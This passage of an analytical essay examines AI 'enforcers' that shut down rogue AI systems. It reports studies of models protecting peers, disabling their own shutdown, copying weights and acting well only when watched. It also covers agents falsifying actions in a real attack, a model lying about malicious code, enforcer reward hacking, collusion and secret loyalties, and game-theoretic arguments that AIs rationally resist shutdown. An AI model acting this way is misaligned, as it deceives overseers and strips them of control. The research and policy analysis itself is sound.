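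Critics can object that the tests were staged. Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, but Dawn Song, who led the OpenBrain research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the weight-copying test with software that companies use to operate agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently. A made-up company with a contrived file about workplace trust may still lead a model to role-play, which Song's team lists among the possible causes of the behavior, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine drive to preserve other models.

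*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, supports the direction of the result more than its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose his job. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the employee and the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs, and they may instead be reluctant to get any colleague removed, human or AI.

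Another of its experiments followed OLMo-3-7B through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four protective behaviours hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copying would have seen a large improvement. The experiment covered only one small model, and larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected colleagues less, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to grow with size.

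An enforcer is more likely to protect AIs it knows well, since protection was strongest towards trusted colleagues. The risk is therefore greater for a monitor that has worked beside the same company's agents for months than for a hunter/killer AI pursuing a stranger. In the Hugging Face attack, METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain that inclination. One agent recognised the plan as malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

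An enforcer's privileges let it act on such leniency. A biased analyst can only write a lenient report, which a person may correct, but an enforcer that operates the shutdown can leave the target running. If the enforcer also manages the stored copies of suspended agents, which were proposed above as a way to undo mistakes, it already has the access it would need to save a rogue AI from deletion.

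Knowing about another AI may also make a model harder to switch off. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in about 1 percent of trials when alone and 31 percent when another AI was present. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that the presence of another AI raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. This complicates the case for having several AI enforcers, at least if they know about one another. But Yang also found full compliance among the models, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

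### When the enforcer has the wrong goal

Developers often train AI systems to maximise a score, and for an enforcer they may be tempted to use the number of suppressions because it is easy to count. In the earlier example with a million agents, the enforcer flags 1,010 agents, of which 10 are rogue. Suppressing all of them earns it 1,010 points, while suppressing only the rogue agents would earn it 10. Training on this score therefore favours false positives, and an enforcer capable of planning might even invent evidence against its targets.

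An enforcer that earns a point for each copy it deletes could also raise its score by keeping real threats alive. Suppose a rogue AI has 100 copies and their number doubles every night. An enforcer that deletes all 100 today earns 100 points and then has nothing left to do. If it deletes only 50 each day, the remaining 50 become 100 again by morning, so it earns 150 points by the end of the third day and can continue indefinitely. Each deletion is correct, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

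OpenAI researchers saw something similar in 2016, when they trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing instead of finishing the race, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to greater lengths for a score. METR found many of them already had a way to produce the answers their test required, but wrongly believed the scorer would disqualify them for how they had got those answers. About 7 percent of their transcripts contained falsified actions, all in small trials. These cases show AI systems will exploit a badly chosen score and tamper with the records used to judge them, though nobody has yet caught an enforcer inventing or preserving threats.

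Developers could penalise wrongful suppressions. Suppose an enforcer gains r points for each suppression and loses c points whenever reviewers find that one was wrongful, and the reviewers check a share q of its decisions. If they always recognise a mistake when they check it, suppressing an innocent agent is worth r − qc on average. The penalty deters this only if:

c > r/q

If reviewers check 1 percent of suppressions, the penalty must be more than 100 times the reward. A penalty that large would also discourage the enforcer from acting on doubtful cases, which is a serious drawback if missing a rogue AI is far worse than stopping a legitimate one. The penalty also wouldn't deter the enforcer from keeping threats alive to earn rewards for suppressing them, because those suppressions are correct. Rewarding the enforcer for low overall damage would remove that incentive, provided somebody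 else measures the damage. Otherwise the enforcer could improve its score by underreporting damage. If suppressions rose but independently measured damage didn't fall, that would be a good reason to investigate.

A misaligned enforcer would be much harder to correct once it had removed the other systems able to stop it. Models with the hacking skills that an enforcer needs have already gone beyond their instructions in tests. According to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a real developer to accept it, and then lied about what it had done. The tests were of offensive hacking, so the attack itself was within the spirit of the exercise, but involving a real person was not. The rest of the case for expecting a takeover by an enforcer has very uneven support:

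| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a goal that the makers did not intend | Observed in the boat race and other systems |
| An AI with such a goal resists being switched off | Observed in some models in staged tests, with widely varying rates |
| It also attacks other enforcers | Argument, with a weak precedent in viruses that disabled antivirus software |
| People accept these attacks as legitimate enforcement | Argument |
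| With its rivals gone, nothing can stop it | Argument, and false if people can still cut its power |

An ordinary rogue AI that attacked security software would reveal itself, because it has no permission to do so. An enforcer has permission to suppress dangerous software, and another enforcer can easily look dangerous. If three enforcers need two votes to remove anything, a misaligned one could persuade a second, perhaps with false evidence, that the third has gone rogue, and the two could remove it. The remaining honest enforcer could not then remove the misaligned one, because it has only one vote. If the accused were barred from voting and the other enforcer's vote were enough, whichever acted first could delete the other. People would have to keep the power to remove or restore an enforcer, even if they let enforcers vote on everything else.

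### How far the usual remedies help

Narrow tools avoid much of the danger of misalignment, and they have no sympathy for what they delete. But they can still be hijacked. Orion was an ordinary program with no goals, and the intruders were still able to use it. The best protection against hijacking is to give the tool only the access it needs, although a weaker enforcer may also lose to a stronger rogue AI.

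Expiring credentials limit how long an intruder can use what he steals. If an enforcer's permission lasts an hour, somebody who copies it at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. But an intruder hidden inside the enforcer's own software, as in Orion, would receive each new permission too. Expiry also helps against a misaligned enforcer, which loses its power unless people renew it. They would need independent evidence before each renewal, but they would be tempted to renew automatically, because a lapse would leave them unprotected.

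Separate hardware is most valuable for keeping records. A machine separate from the enforcer, as Nvidia's Sentry is from the agents it monitors, could store a copy of every action the enforcer takes and block any later changes. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support. Several agents realised that they could edit the logs in their own environment, but concluded that these were not the records that mattered. METR saw no agent alter its transcript afterwards, although it could not rule this out entirely. If both machines took software from the same supplier, an intruder who tampered with its updates could still reach both.

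Independent testers can check for leniency as well as missed attacks. Dietrich, whose system uses one AI to supervise several others, recommends hiding the names of the underlying models from the supervisor and keeping the layers of monitoring independent. He also suggests giving a model the same task with and without signs that people are watching, and treating a consistent difference as a failure. He has not yet tested these measures on his system. Hiding names may achieve little if, as the replication suggests, models protect human employees as readily as they protect other models. Hiding the consequences might help more. One system could be asked only whether an agent broke a rule, and a separate program could decide on the suppression. The first system would then not know that its answer could lead to a shutdown, unless it worked out what its answers were for.

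Testers also need access to the enforcer and to its training. METR could not query the main model behind the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants future investigations to establish whether separate copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If an enforcer were under investigation, its owners would need other protection in the meantime, or they would have to keep running a system they no longer trusted.

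## Who commands the enforcer, and how it can concentrate power

An enforcer that has not been hacked, follows its instructions and gets the facts right can still do great harm, because whoever gives the instructions may misuse it. A commander who controls the definition of "rogue" could do this without tampering with the software.

### How defining "rogue" becomes power over people

An AI system counts as rogue only if it has escaped the control of the people responsible for it, so somebody must first decide who is responsible. Suppose that only licensed operators can be legally responsible for an AI system. A system whose owner has no licence then counts as rogue even if it obeys its owner, and an enforcer that stops it is applying the definition correctly. Whoever issues the licences therefore decides which AI systems may run, even if the law's only stated purpose is safety.

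This power grows as people do more of their work through AI. If the enforcer stopped a small company's agents today, its staff could usually do the work by hand. But if agents later process its orders, pay its suppliers and answer its customers, and nobody on the staff remembers how to do these jobs, stopping the agents would close the company. A newspaper, a trade union or an army that depended on agents in this way would also be unable to operate without them.

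Even a pause can be enough to concentrate power. The earlier calculations assumed that a pause does a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful deletion, which may be reasonable for most businesses. But if the enforcer pauses a political party's campaign agents for the last two days before an election, the agents come back undamaged but too late to affect the vote, and the enforcer's records would show only a short, reversible precaution.

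Payment companies have already used a chokepoint this way. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, although no court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks later said it lost 95 percent of its revenue as a result. Supporters were still free to donate but had lost the convenient ways to do so.

Misuse on a smaller scale would be hard to detect. Suppose an enforcer wrongly stops 0.1 percent of legitimate agents at each daily check, and its commander secretly raises that rate to 1 percent for a rival's agents, which make up 5 percent of the total. Over 30 days, each of the rival's agents would have about a 26 percent chance of being wrongly stopped, compared with about 3 percent for other agents. The rival's customers would soon look for a more reliable supplier. But the overall error rate would rise only from 0.1 to 0.145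 percent, so the commander could still advertise a rounded accuracy of 99.9 percent on legitimate agents.

A broader definition of "rogue" gives the commander more discretion over which AIs to suppress. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) also counts a powerful AI as rogue if it pursues harmful goals on its operator's orders. That covers the thief's agent, which the narrower definition leaves out. But somebody must then judge which goals are harmful, and governments often consider their opponents' goals harmful.

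### When a company polices its rivals

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulations that govern them and shape those regulations for their own benefit. The state can compel people, which even the richest company cannot. A company gains more from state control over who may enter its business than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new competitors who will share it. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, although freight was growing and applicants filed more than 5,000 requests for new certificates each year.

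His most detailed example is the railroads, which were losing business to trucks by 1930. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across 48 states. The limits were stricter where railroads carried goods over shorter distances, because trucks threatened them most there. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks and the roads were better.

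Heavy trucks really do damage poor roads, so the weight limits could serve both the public and the railroads, and a legislator could vote for them sincerely. A company with influence over an AI enforcer's rules would likewise seldom need to invent a danger. Suppose a large AI company persuades the authorities that an enforcer should stop any agent without an approved monitor. The rule would have a sound safety reason, but it would also shut out people who download an open model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on their own machines. Many of them would have to pay for access to a closed model, perhaps the company's own. The rule would also have hindered the defenders at Hugging Face, who analysed the July attack with a downloaded model.

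Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. Even rules that improve health or safety on balance can favour large, established firms, because those firms can more easily bear the costs. Peltzman's examples are the approval process for new drugs in the United States and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. If certification by an enforcer cost $2 million a year, that would be $2 per customer for a company with a million customers and $2,000 per customer for a company with 1,000.

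Stigler probably claimed too much in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, but still recommended it. People now routinely cite it for the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article.

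AI companies do not all behave as the simple theory predicts, either. Several heads of leading laboratories have called for regulation, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang says such calls are a distraction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that sceptics consider the laboratories' calls self-serving, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google face an antitrust lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to slow AI development. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, but they can more easily ask who loses under a proposed rule and whether a rule less damaging to competitors would protect the public equally well.

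### One supplier for the machines and the watchdog

Nvidia's chips run most AI models, and its Open Agent Safety Platform can stop agents that run on its machines. But Help Net Security reported that the organisations using the platform set the limits, so Nvidia does not command it.

Nvidia also opposes some kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber rejects proposals to build controls into the company's chips that could disable them remotely without the user's consent. He compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the authorities. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls. Nvidia could reasonably say that Sentry, the hardware half of its platform,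 meets the same standard because the customer chooses it and sets its rules.

But someone else could command the same hardware. If a government required every data centre to accept suppression orders from an official, or if Nvidia made its own rules a condition of support, Sentry would become much like the kill switch that Reber opposes.

For now, Nvidia would more likely gain power through sales. If insurers or regulators required a watchdog on separate hardware, and only Nvidia had one ready, customers would have to buy the networking chip that Sentry runs on along with Nvidia's processors. The US Department of Justice has been exploring whether Nvidia already did something similar by unfairly offering more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which relays a Reuters report. Neither outlet connects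 that inquiry with Sentry, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, for $12.93 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the platform has more than three million open-weight models and 18 million developers as users. Officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It could then disadvantage a model by making it hard to find, optimising other models to run faster on Nvidia chips, or shipping a watchdog whose default rules treat the model as suspicious.

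Nvidia has good commercial reasons not to do this to open models, since people who run them need chips. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) reported that in July the company launched an alliance that promotes open-weight systems as a way to prevent the concentration of power. Hugging Face is one of the partners, and Huang has promised that developers will not need Nvidia hardware to use it. Rival chipmakers have more reason to fear Nvidia than model developers do.

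Nvidia's interests could also make its watchdog too lenient. Customers may buy fewer chips if the watchdog keeps stopping their agents, so Nvidia has a reason to choose default rules that rarely stop anything. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that broad restrictions on AI, which Huang opposes, would probably reduce his sales.

### A government that needs fewer willing officials

A government could use an enforcer against its opponents by applying security rules selectively. It might accuse an opposition party's AI agents of spreading foreign propaganda, or a newspaper's research agents of breaking into official databases. Such accusations are sometimes true, so even an honest government would want the authority to act on them. Bengio warns that governments could also use AI for surveillance and policing to strengthen their hold on power.

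Governments have long banned parties and closed newspapers, but they have needed many people to do it. Even a dictator's soldiers, police and civil servants can refuse an order, delay it or leak it. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but special forces officers refused to attack. If AI systems replace such people, and their makers build them to obey one leader rather than the law, this check disappears. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, calls this the problem of singular loyalty.

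An enforcer could weaken the check that officials place on a government, even while people still do most other government work. Suppose a government wants to shut down the agents of 10,000 organisations, and needs 500 officials to do it by hand. If each official has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the plan, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 99 percent. If an enforcer lets the government do it with five officials, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

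An enforcer could also remove one of the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose, training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Suppose an AI in an interior ministry refuses an unlawful order from the minister officially responsible for it. The minister can truthfully report that it no longer obeys him. If the enforcer checks only whether the minister controls the AI, it will delete the AI, and he can replace it with one that obeys him. Protecting such refusals would require the enforcer's rules to make official AI systems answerable to the law as well as to ministers, and someone other than the minister to settle the dispute.

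### A small group with a secret enforcer

A group inside a company or government might seize power without its institution's consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe two further ways AI could help such a group. One is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the law or its customers but secretly advances someone else's interests. The intruders who hijacked Orion had to break into SolarWinds first, but a chief executive or a few senior engineers could train a secret loyalty into an AI before anyone else used it.

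An enforcer's secret loyalty might be only an exception for the group's own agents. It might also stay dormant until a particular date or message, after which the enforcer would treat the agents of the army or the courts as rogue. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal AI could train the same loyalty into the next one.

The other way is exclusive access, where a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else has and use it to plan, design weapons or break into computers. A company that let only five employees use its best hacking system would normally have to explain why. If the system were part of a hunter/killer project, the company could plausibly answer that criminals or rogue AIs able to study the hunter might learn to evade it. The same secrecy would keep the public, and perhaps most of the company's own staff, from knowing what the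 five were doing with it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several independent groups to share access to the most capable systems.

Control of an enforcer alone would not be enough to carry out a coup today. An enforcer can stop software, but it cannot occupy a television station or arrest a judge, and most soldiers and officials are still people. Under lawful command, it might prevent a coup by stopping the AI systems that the plotters relied on. The danger would arise mainly once AI does much of the work of armies and ministries. But governments may decide who commands the enforcer long before then, and changing that later would mean taking power away from whoever held it.

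People who use AI to seize power might also fail to keep it. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If so, an enforcer that makes a human coup easier also makes an AI takeover more likely.

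### The case for central policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) argues that some dangers may nevertheless require strong central policing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (beneficial but also somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 people to stop.

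Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would require much more effective policing and global governance. His extreme illustration is a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI helps to monitor the recordings. He does not recommend building such a system now, and he warns that it could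 entrench tyranny.

A powerful AI that anyone could copy, and that usually went rogue, would be close to what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The world would need a way to stop the dangerous copies wherever they ran. If no enforcer existed and a rogue AI took over, the result would be a singleton, Bostrom's earlier term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Objecting that an enforcer concentrates power is therefore not enough, because a successful rogue AI would also concentrate power and nobody could vote it out.

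This is a strong reply, but it justifies an enforcer only if the enforcer lowers the total risk. Suppose that without one, a rogue AI has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over. The enforcer prevents four-fifths of those takeovers, but creates a 0.5 percent chance each year that somebody permanently seizes power through it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the enforcer lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent (0.2 + 0.5) and is worth having. But if better security had already cut the risk of a rogue AI takeover to 0.6 percent, adding the enforcer would raise the total to about 0.62 percent (0.12 + 0.5), and the world would be slightly safer without it.

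These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. But they show that an enforcer can be worth having in an emergency and worth dismantling later. Its commander would probably have the best information about how many rogue AIs remained, and a strong reason to exaggerate the number. Goertzel allowed his AI Nanny 200 years, which would give it a long time to find reasons to stay in power.

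### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio wants defensive AI that no single party commands. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he proposes a "plan B" in case regulation fails to stop dangerous systems: a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, with the sole mission of defending humanity against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories.

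He rejects commercial laboratories because investors expect growth, which gives managers a reason to neglect safety and keep discoveries from competitors. He also rejects control by one government, which might use the technology against other countries or its own opponents. The rules of the laboratories he proposes would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and possibly pool some of their money and computing power. The laboratories would share their progress, so that if one of them created a rogue AI, or its country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength to oppose it.

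Bengio's proposal directly addresses exclusive access, because several laboratories would hold the same capabilities. They could also try different approaches, which would reduce the danger of shared errors. But Bengio would have them work closely with national security agencies to deploy their defences, so governments might regain much of the power to use an enforcer. His ban on seeking dominance covers the laboratories, and it would have to cover those agencies too. Even then, a government could obey the ban abroad while using the enforcer against opponents at home, unless the rules expressly prevented that.

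Bengio also wants secrecy, since publishing the defences would help criminals and rogue AIs evade them. Citizens would then have to trust laboratories whose most important work they could not see. Sharing secrets among more laboratories also creates more places where they could be stolen. If each laboratory had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak each year, ten laboratories would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one, assuming the risks were independent. The umbrella organisation could have each laboratory withhold details that the others did not need, but the balance of power depends on the laboratories sharing enough to stay equal.

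Equality among the partners would be hard to achieve even without secrecy. A country with most of the chips and the best researchers would have little reason to give its partners an equal system, and could threaten to leave if they outvoted it. Pooled computing would help only if the machines were spread across several countries so that the strongest member could not switch them all off, but that member would probably be paying for most of them.

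The network would also exclude countries that are not democracies. Bengio fears that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI to protect their power, and that without checks and balances their leaders would act too confidently on mistaken beliefs. He would link the umbrella organisation to the United Nations and share some safety methods with every country, partly to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power, but he would keep advances in AI capability secret. An excluded government would see a group of rivals secretly developing the world's most capable AI, and would have only their promise that the purpose was defensive.

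Governments have not publicly established such a network. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that develops his Scientist AI design and got its initial funding mainly from philanthropists. LawZero shares the plan's nonprofit form and concern with safety, but one laboratory cannot provide the balance between equals that he wanted. Since 2024, several governments have also linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. Those institutes mainly study and test AI systems and share their methods, and they are not responsible for building defensive superintelligence.

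### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to restrain one another through threats instead of a shared institution. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, or seems likely to lose control of it, the others sabotage its project. The threat of sabotage gives each government less reason to start such a project.

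Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Spies would first learn what a project is doing. A rival could then secretly corrupt its training data or the model's weights. If that failed, the rival might openly attack the computers or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think large projects will remain vulnerable, because above-ground data centres cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles and building underground could take three to five times as long. They regard MAIM as already in place, so governments need only recognise and maintain it.

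Deterrence requires much less trust than Bengio's network and leaves no single organisation in charge. But it works only against opponents with something to lose. The threat of losing a large data centre can deter a state, but a rogue AI that has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers presents no comparable target. Sabotage might also create new dangers, since a model with corrupted weights may behave less predictably than its makers expect.

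The threat of sabotage by rival states is another reason not to build a powerful enforcer. If the United States developed a hunter/killer AI that could enter computers anywhere, China could hardly tell it apart from a weapon for gaining dominance, and might sabotage it. The same could happen to Bengio's network. Hendrycks and colleagues direct most of their criticism of AI monopolies at a proposed American Manhattan Project for AI, but they classify an international "CERN for AI" as a variant of the same strategy. Bengio's network of laboratories would be less centralised than a CERN for AI, though a government outside the network might not see much difference.

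False positives would be extremely dangerous in such a system, because bombing any suspected site could start a war. Suppose one of 100 large data centres houses a dangerous project. A rival's spies have a 90 percent chance of recognising it, but they also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the others. On average, only about 15 percent of the suspected sites would house a dangerous project. If inspections cut the share of harmless sites wrongly suspected to 0.5 percent, that figure would rise to about 65 percent.

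Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections so that states can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that an AI could inspect a site's code and report only whether the site complied with the rules, which would protect its secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and it would have a limited version of the enforcer's power to decide which systems are dangerous.

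They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project without attacking it. These might combine some of Bengio's shared control with the protection that deterrence offers, at least for data centres whose owners agreed to install them. But the states would have to decide how many of them must consent to use a switch. If one is enough, any member can threaten to shut down another's hospitals and banks along with its AI. If all must consent, the owner of a dangerous project can veto its shutdown. A majority rule that denied the owner a vote would avoid both problems, but a powerful state might refuse to join under it.

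## How other AI systems may respond to the threat of suppression

The threat of sabotage may restrain a government because the government has a lot to lose. The threat of suppression could similarly restrain an AI system that plans ahead and can only achieve its goals by continuing to run. Such a system might follow the rules so that an enforcer leaves it alone. But it might also hide, copy itself elsewhere or attack the enforcer first. Its choice would depend partly on how often the enforcer makes mistakes.

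### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose an AI agent can either cooperate, by doing its work within the rules, or defect, by escaping or attacking. Judged by the agent's own goals, cooperating is worth C unless an enforcer suppresses it by mistake, which happens with probability s. Defecting is worth D if it succeeds, which happens with probability q. Suppression and failure are both worth 0. The agent does better by cooperating when:

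(1 − s)C > qD

Suppose C is 10, D is 20 and q is 0.3. Defecting is then worth 0.3 × 20, or 6. If s is 0.1, cooperating is worth 9, so the agent cooperates. If s is 0.5, cooperating is worth only 5, so the agent defects, even though its goals haven't changed. The agent switches to defecting once s exceeds 0.4.

If better enforcement cuts q to 0.1, defecting is worth only 2, and the agent cooperates as long as s is below 0.8. The same enforcer can therefore deter defection by stopping defectors and encourage it by mistakenly stopping cooperators.

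| Enforcer | s | q | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Inaccurate and weak | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |
| Accurate and strong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 2 |
| Inaccurate but strong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Very broad definition of "rogue" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |

The enforcer with the broad definition stops more defectors than the accurate but weak one, but it also gives a previously cooperative agent a reason to defect.

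A strong enforcer seems able to deter defection even if it makes many mistakes, but only once it is running. Suppose an agent learns that a strong but inaccurate enforcer will be switched on next month. If the agent waits, its best option will be to cooperate, for a payoff of 5. If it defects today, while q is still 0.3, its expected payoff is 6, so it defects today. An agent expecting an accurate enforcer would have no reason to defect early, because cooperating would be worth 9.

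Even a low error rate can add up to a high s. At the 0.1 percent daily rate of false alarms used earlier, a legitimate agent has about a 52 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in two years. If every false alarm led to deletion, that risk would push the agent past the tipping point when the enforcer is weak. But if people restored nine in ten wrongly suppressed agents with their work intact, cooperating would still be worth 9.5 at an s of 0.5, so pauses and appeals would deter defection as well as protect owners.

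Many agents don't plan this way, so the threat has no effect on them and the enforcer has to stop them itself. Their owners do plan, however, and a company whose legitimate agents keep getting stopped may move them to machines the enforcer cannot monitor. This would make rogue AIs harder to find.

### Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma

When s is close to 1, cooperating is worth almost nothing, and even a slim chance of success makes defecting the better choice. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law will put capable AIs in roughly this position. An AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI has goals that overlap with its own by 40 percent will want to replace that AI if it can get one with 80 percent overlap. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the owner, it also has a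 reason to treat them as opponents.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model relations between humans and AIs as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so suppression by an enforcer would count as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
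| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and the result follows from their order.

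Threatening an AI with further penalties would not deter it from doing more harm, because it already expects the worst penalty. Similarly, if theft is punished by hanging, a thief faces no greater punishment for also killing a witness.

A simple right not to be shut down might help, but Salib and Goldstein consider it fragile. In their example, humans keep the AI running but make it work mostly for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to attacking, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the AI 1,000 and humans 3,000. A promise not to shut the AI down is also hard to believe, since humans give something up by keeping it. If they expect the AI to become stronger than they are, they have a further reason to break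 it while they can.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations do. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, both gain more from 1,667 exchanges than the 5,000 from a lone attack. The AI would also have something to lose, so a court could fine it or bar it from certain business, with small penalties for small offences, and deletion would no longer be the only threat.

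This calculation gives future exchanges the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if an enforcer might delete the AI at any time, the expected gains from trade may never reach 5,000. Suppose the AI makes one exchange a day and has a 0.1 percent chance each day of being wrongly deleted. It can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking is still the better choice. If the daily chance were 0.01 percent, it could expect about 30,000 from trade. An inaccurate enforcer could therefore undo the peace these rights were meant to create.

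### Would rights keep the peace?

An AI with property might buy computing power or weapons and attack later from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would be dangerous if they let an AI become so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain nothing from trade. They would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to report how it used its computing power, and the law could forbid it to invest in weapons or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves without oversight. Somebody would have to detect breaches of these duties, so the proposal might still need an enforcer, though that enforcer could seek a fine before a shutdown.

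Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting AIs rights could not make conflict more likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. That conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose, and they admit that other games are possible. In an assurance game, each side attacks only if it expects the other to attack. Peace would then be possible without property rights, and granting those rights might only add to the danger. The dilemma also does not arise for an AI that people can reliably control, and the article counts current models among such AIs.

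Another difficulty is that trade requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could gain from trade even if it were better than people at everything. A surgeon may hire a gardener who works more slowly than she does, because she earns more by spending the time on surgery. They concede that this fails if the AI needs the energy people use more than it needs their work. *Against Coercion* (2026), which favours inalienable property rights for AIs, argues that a superintelligence would remain loyal after receiving them because violent takeover is an inefficient strategy for an AI whose existence is secure. This argument is less reassuring if the AI could take over easily.

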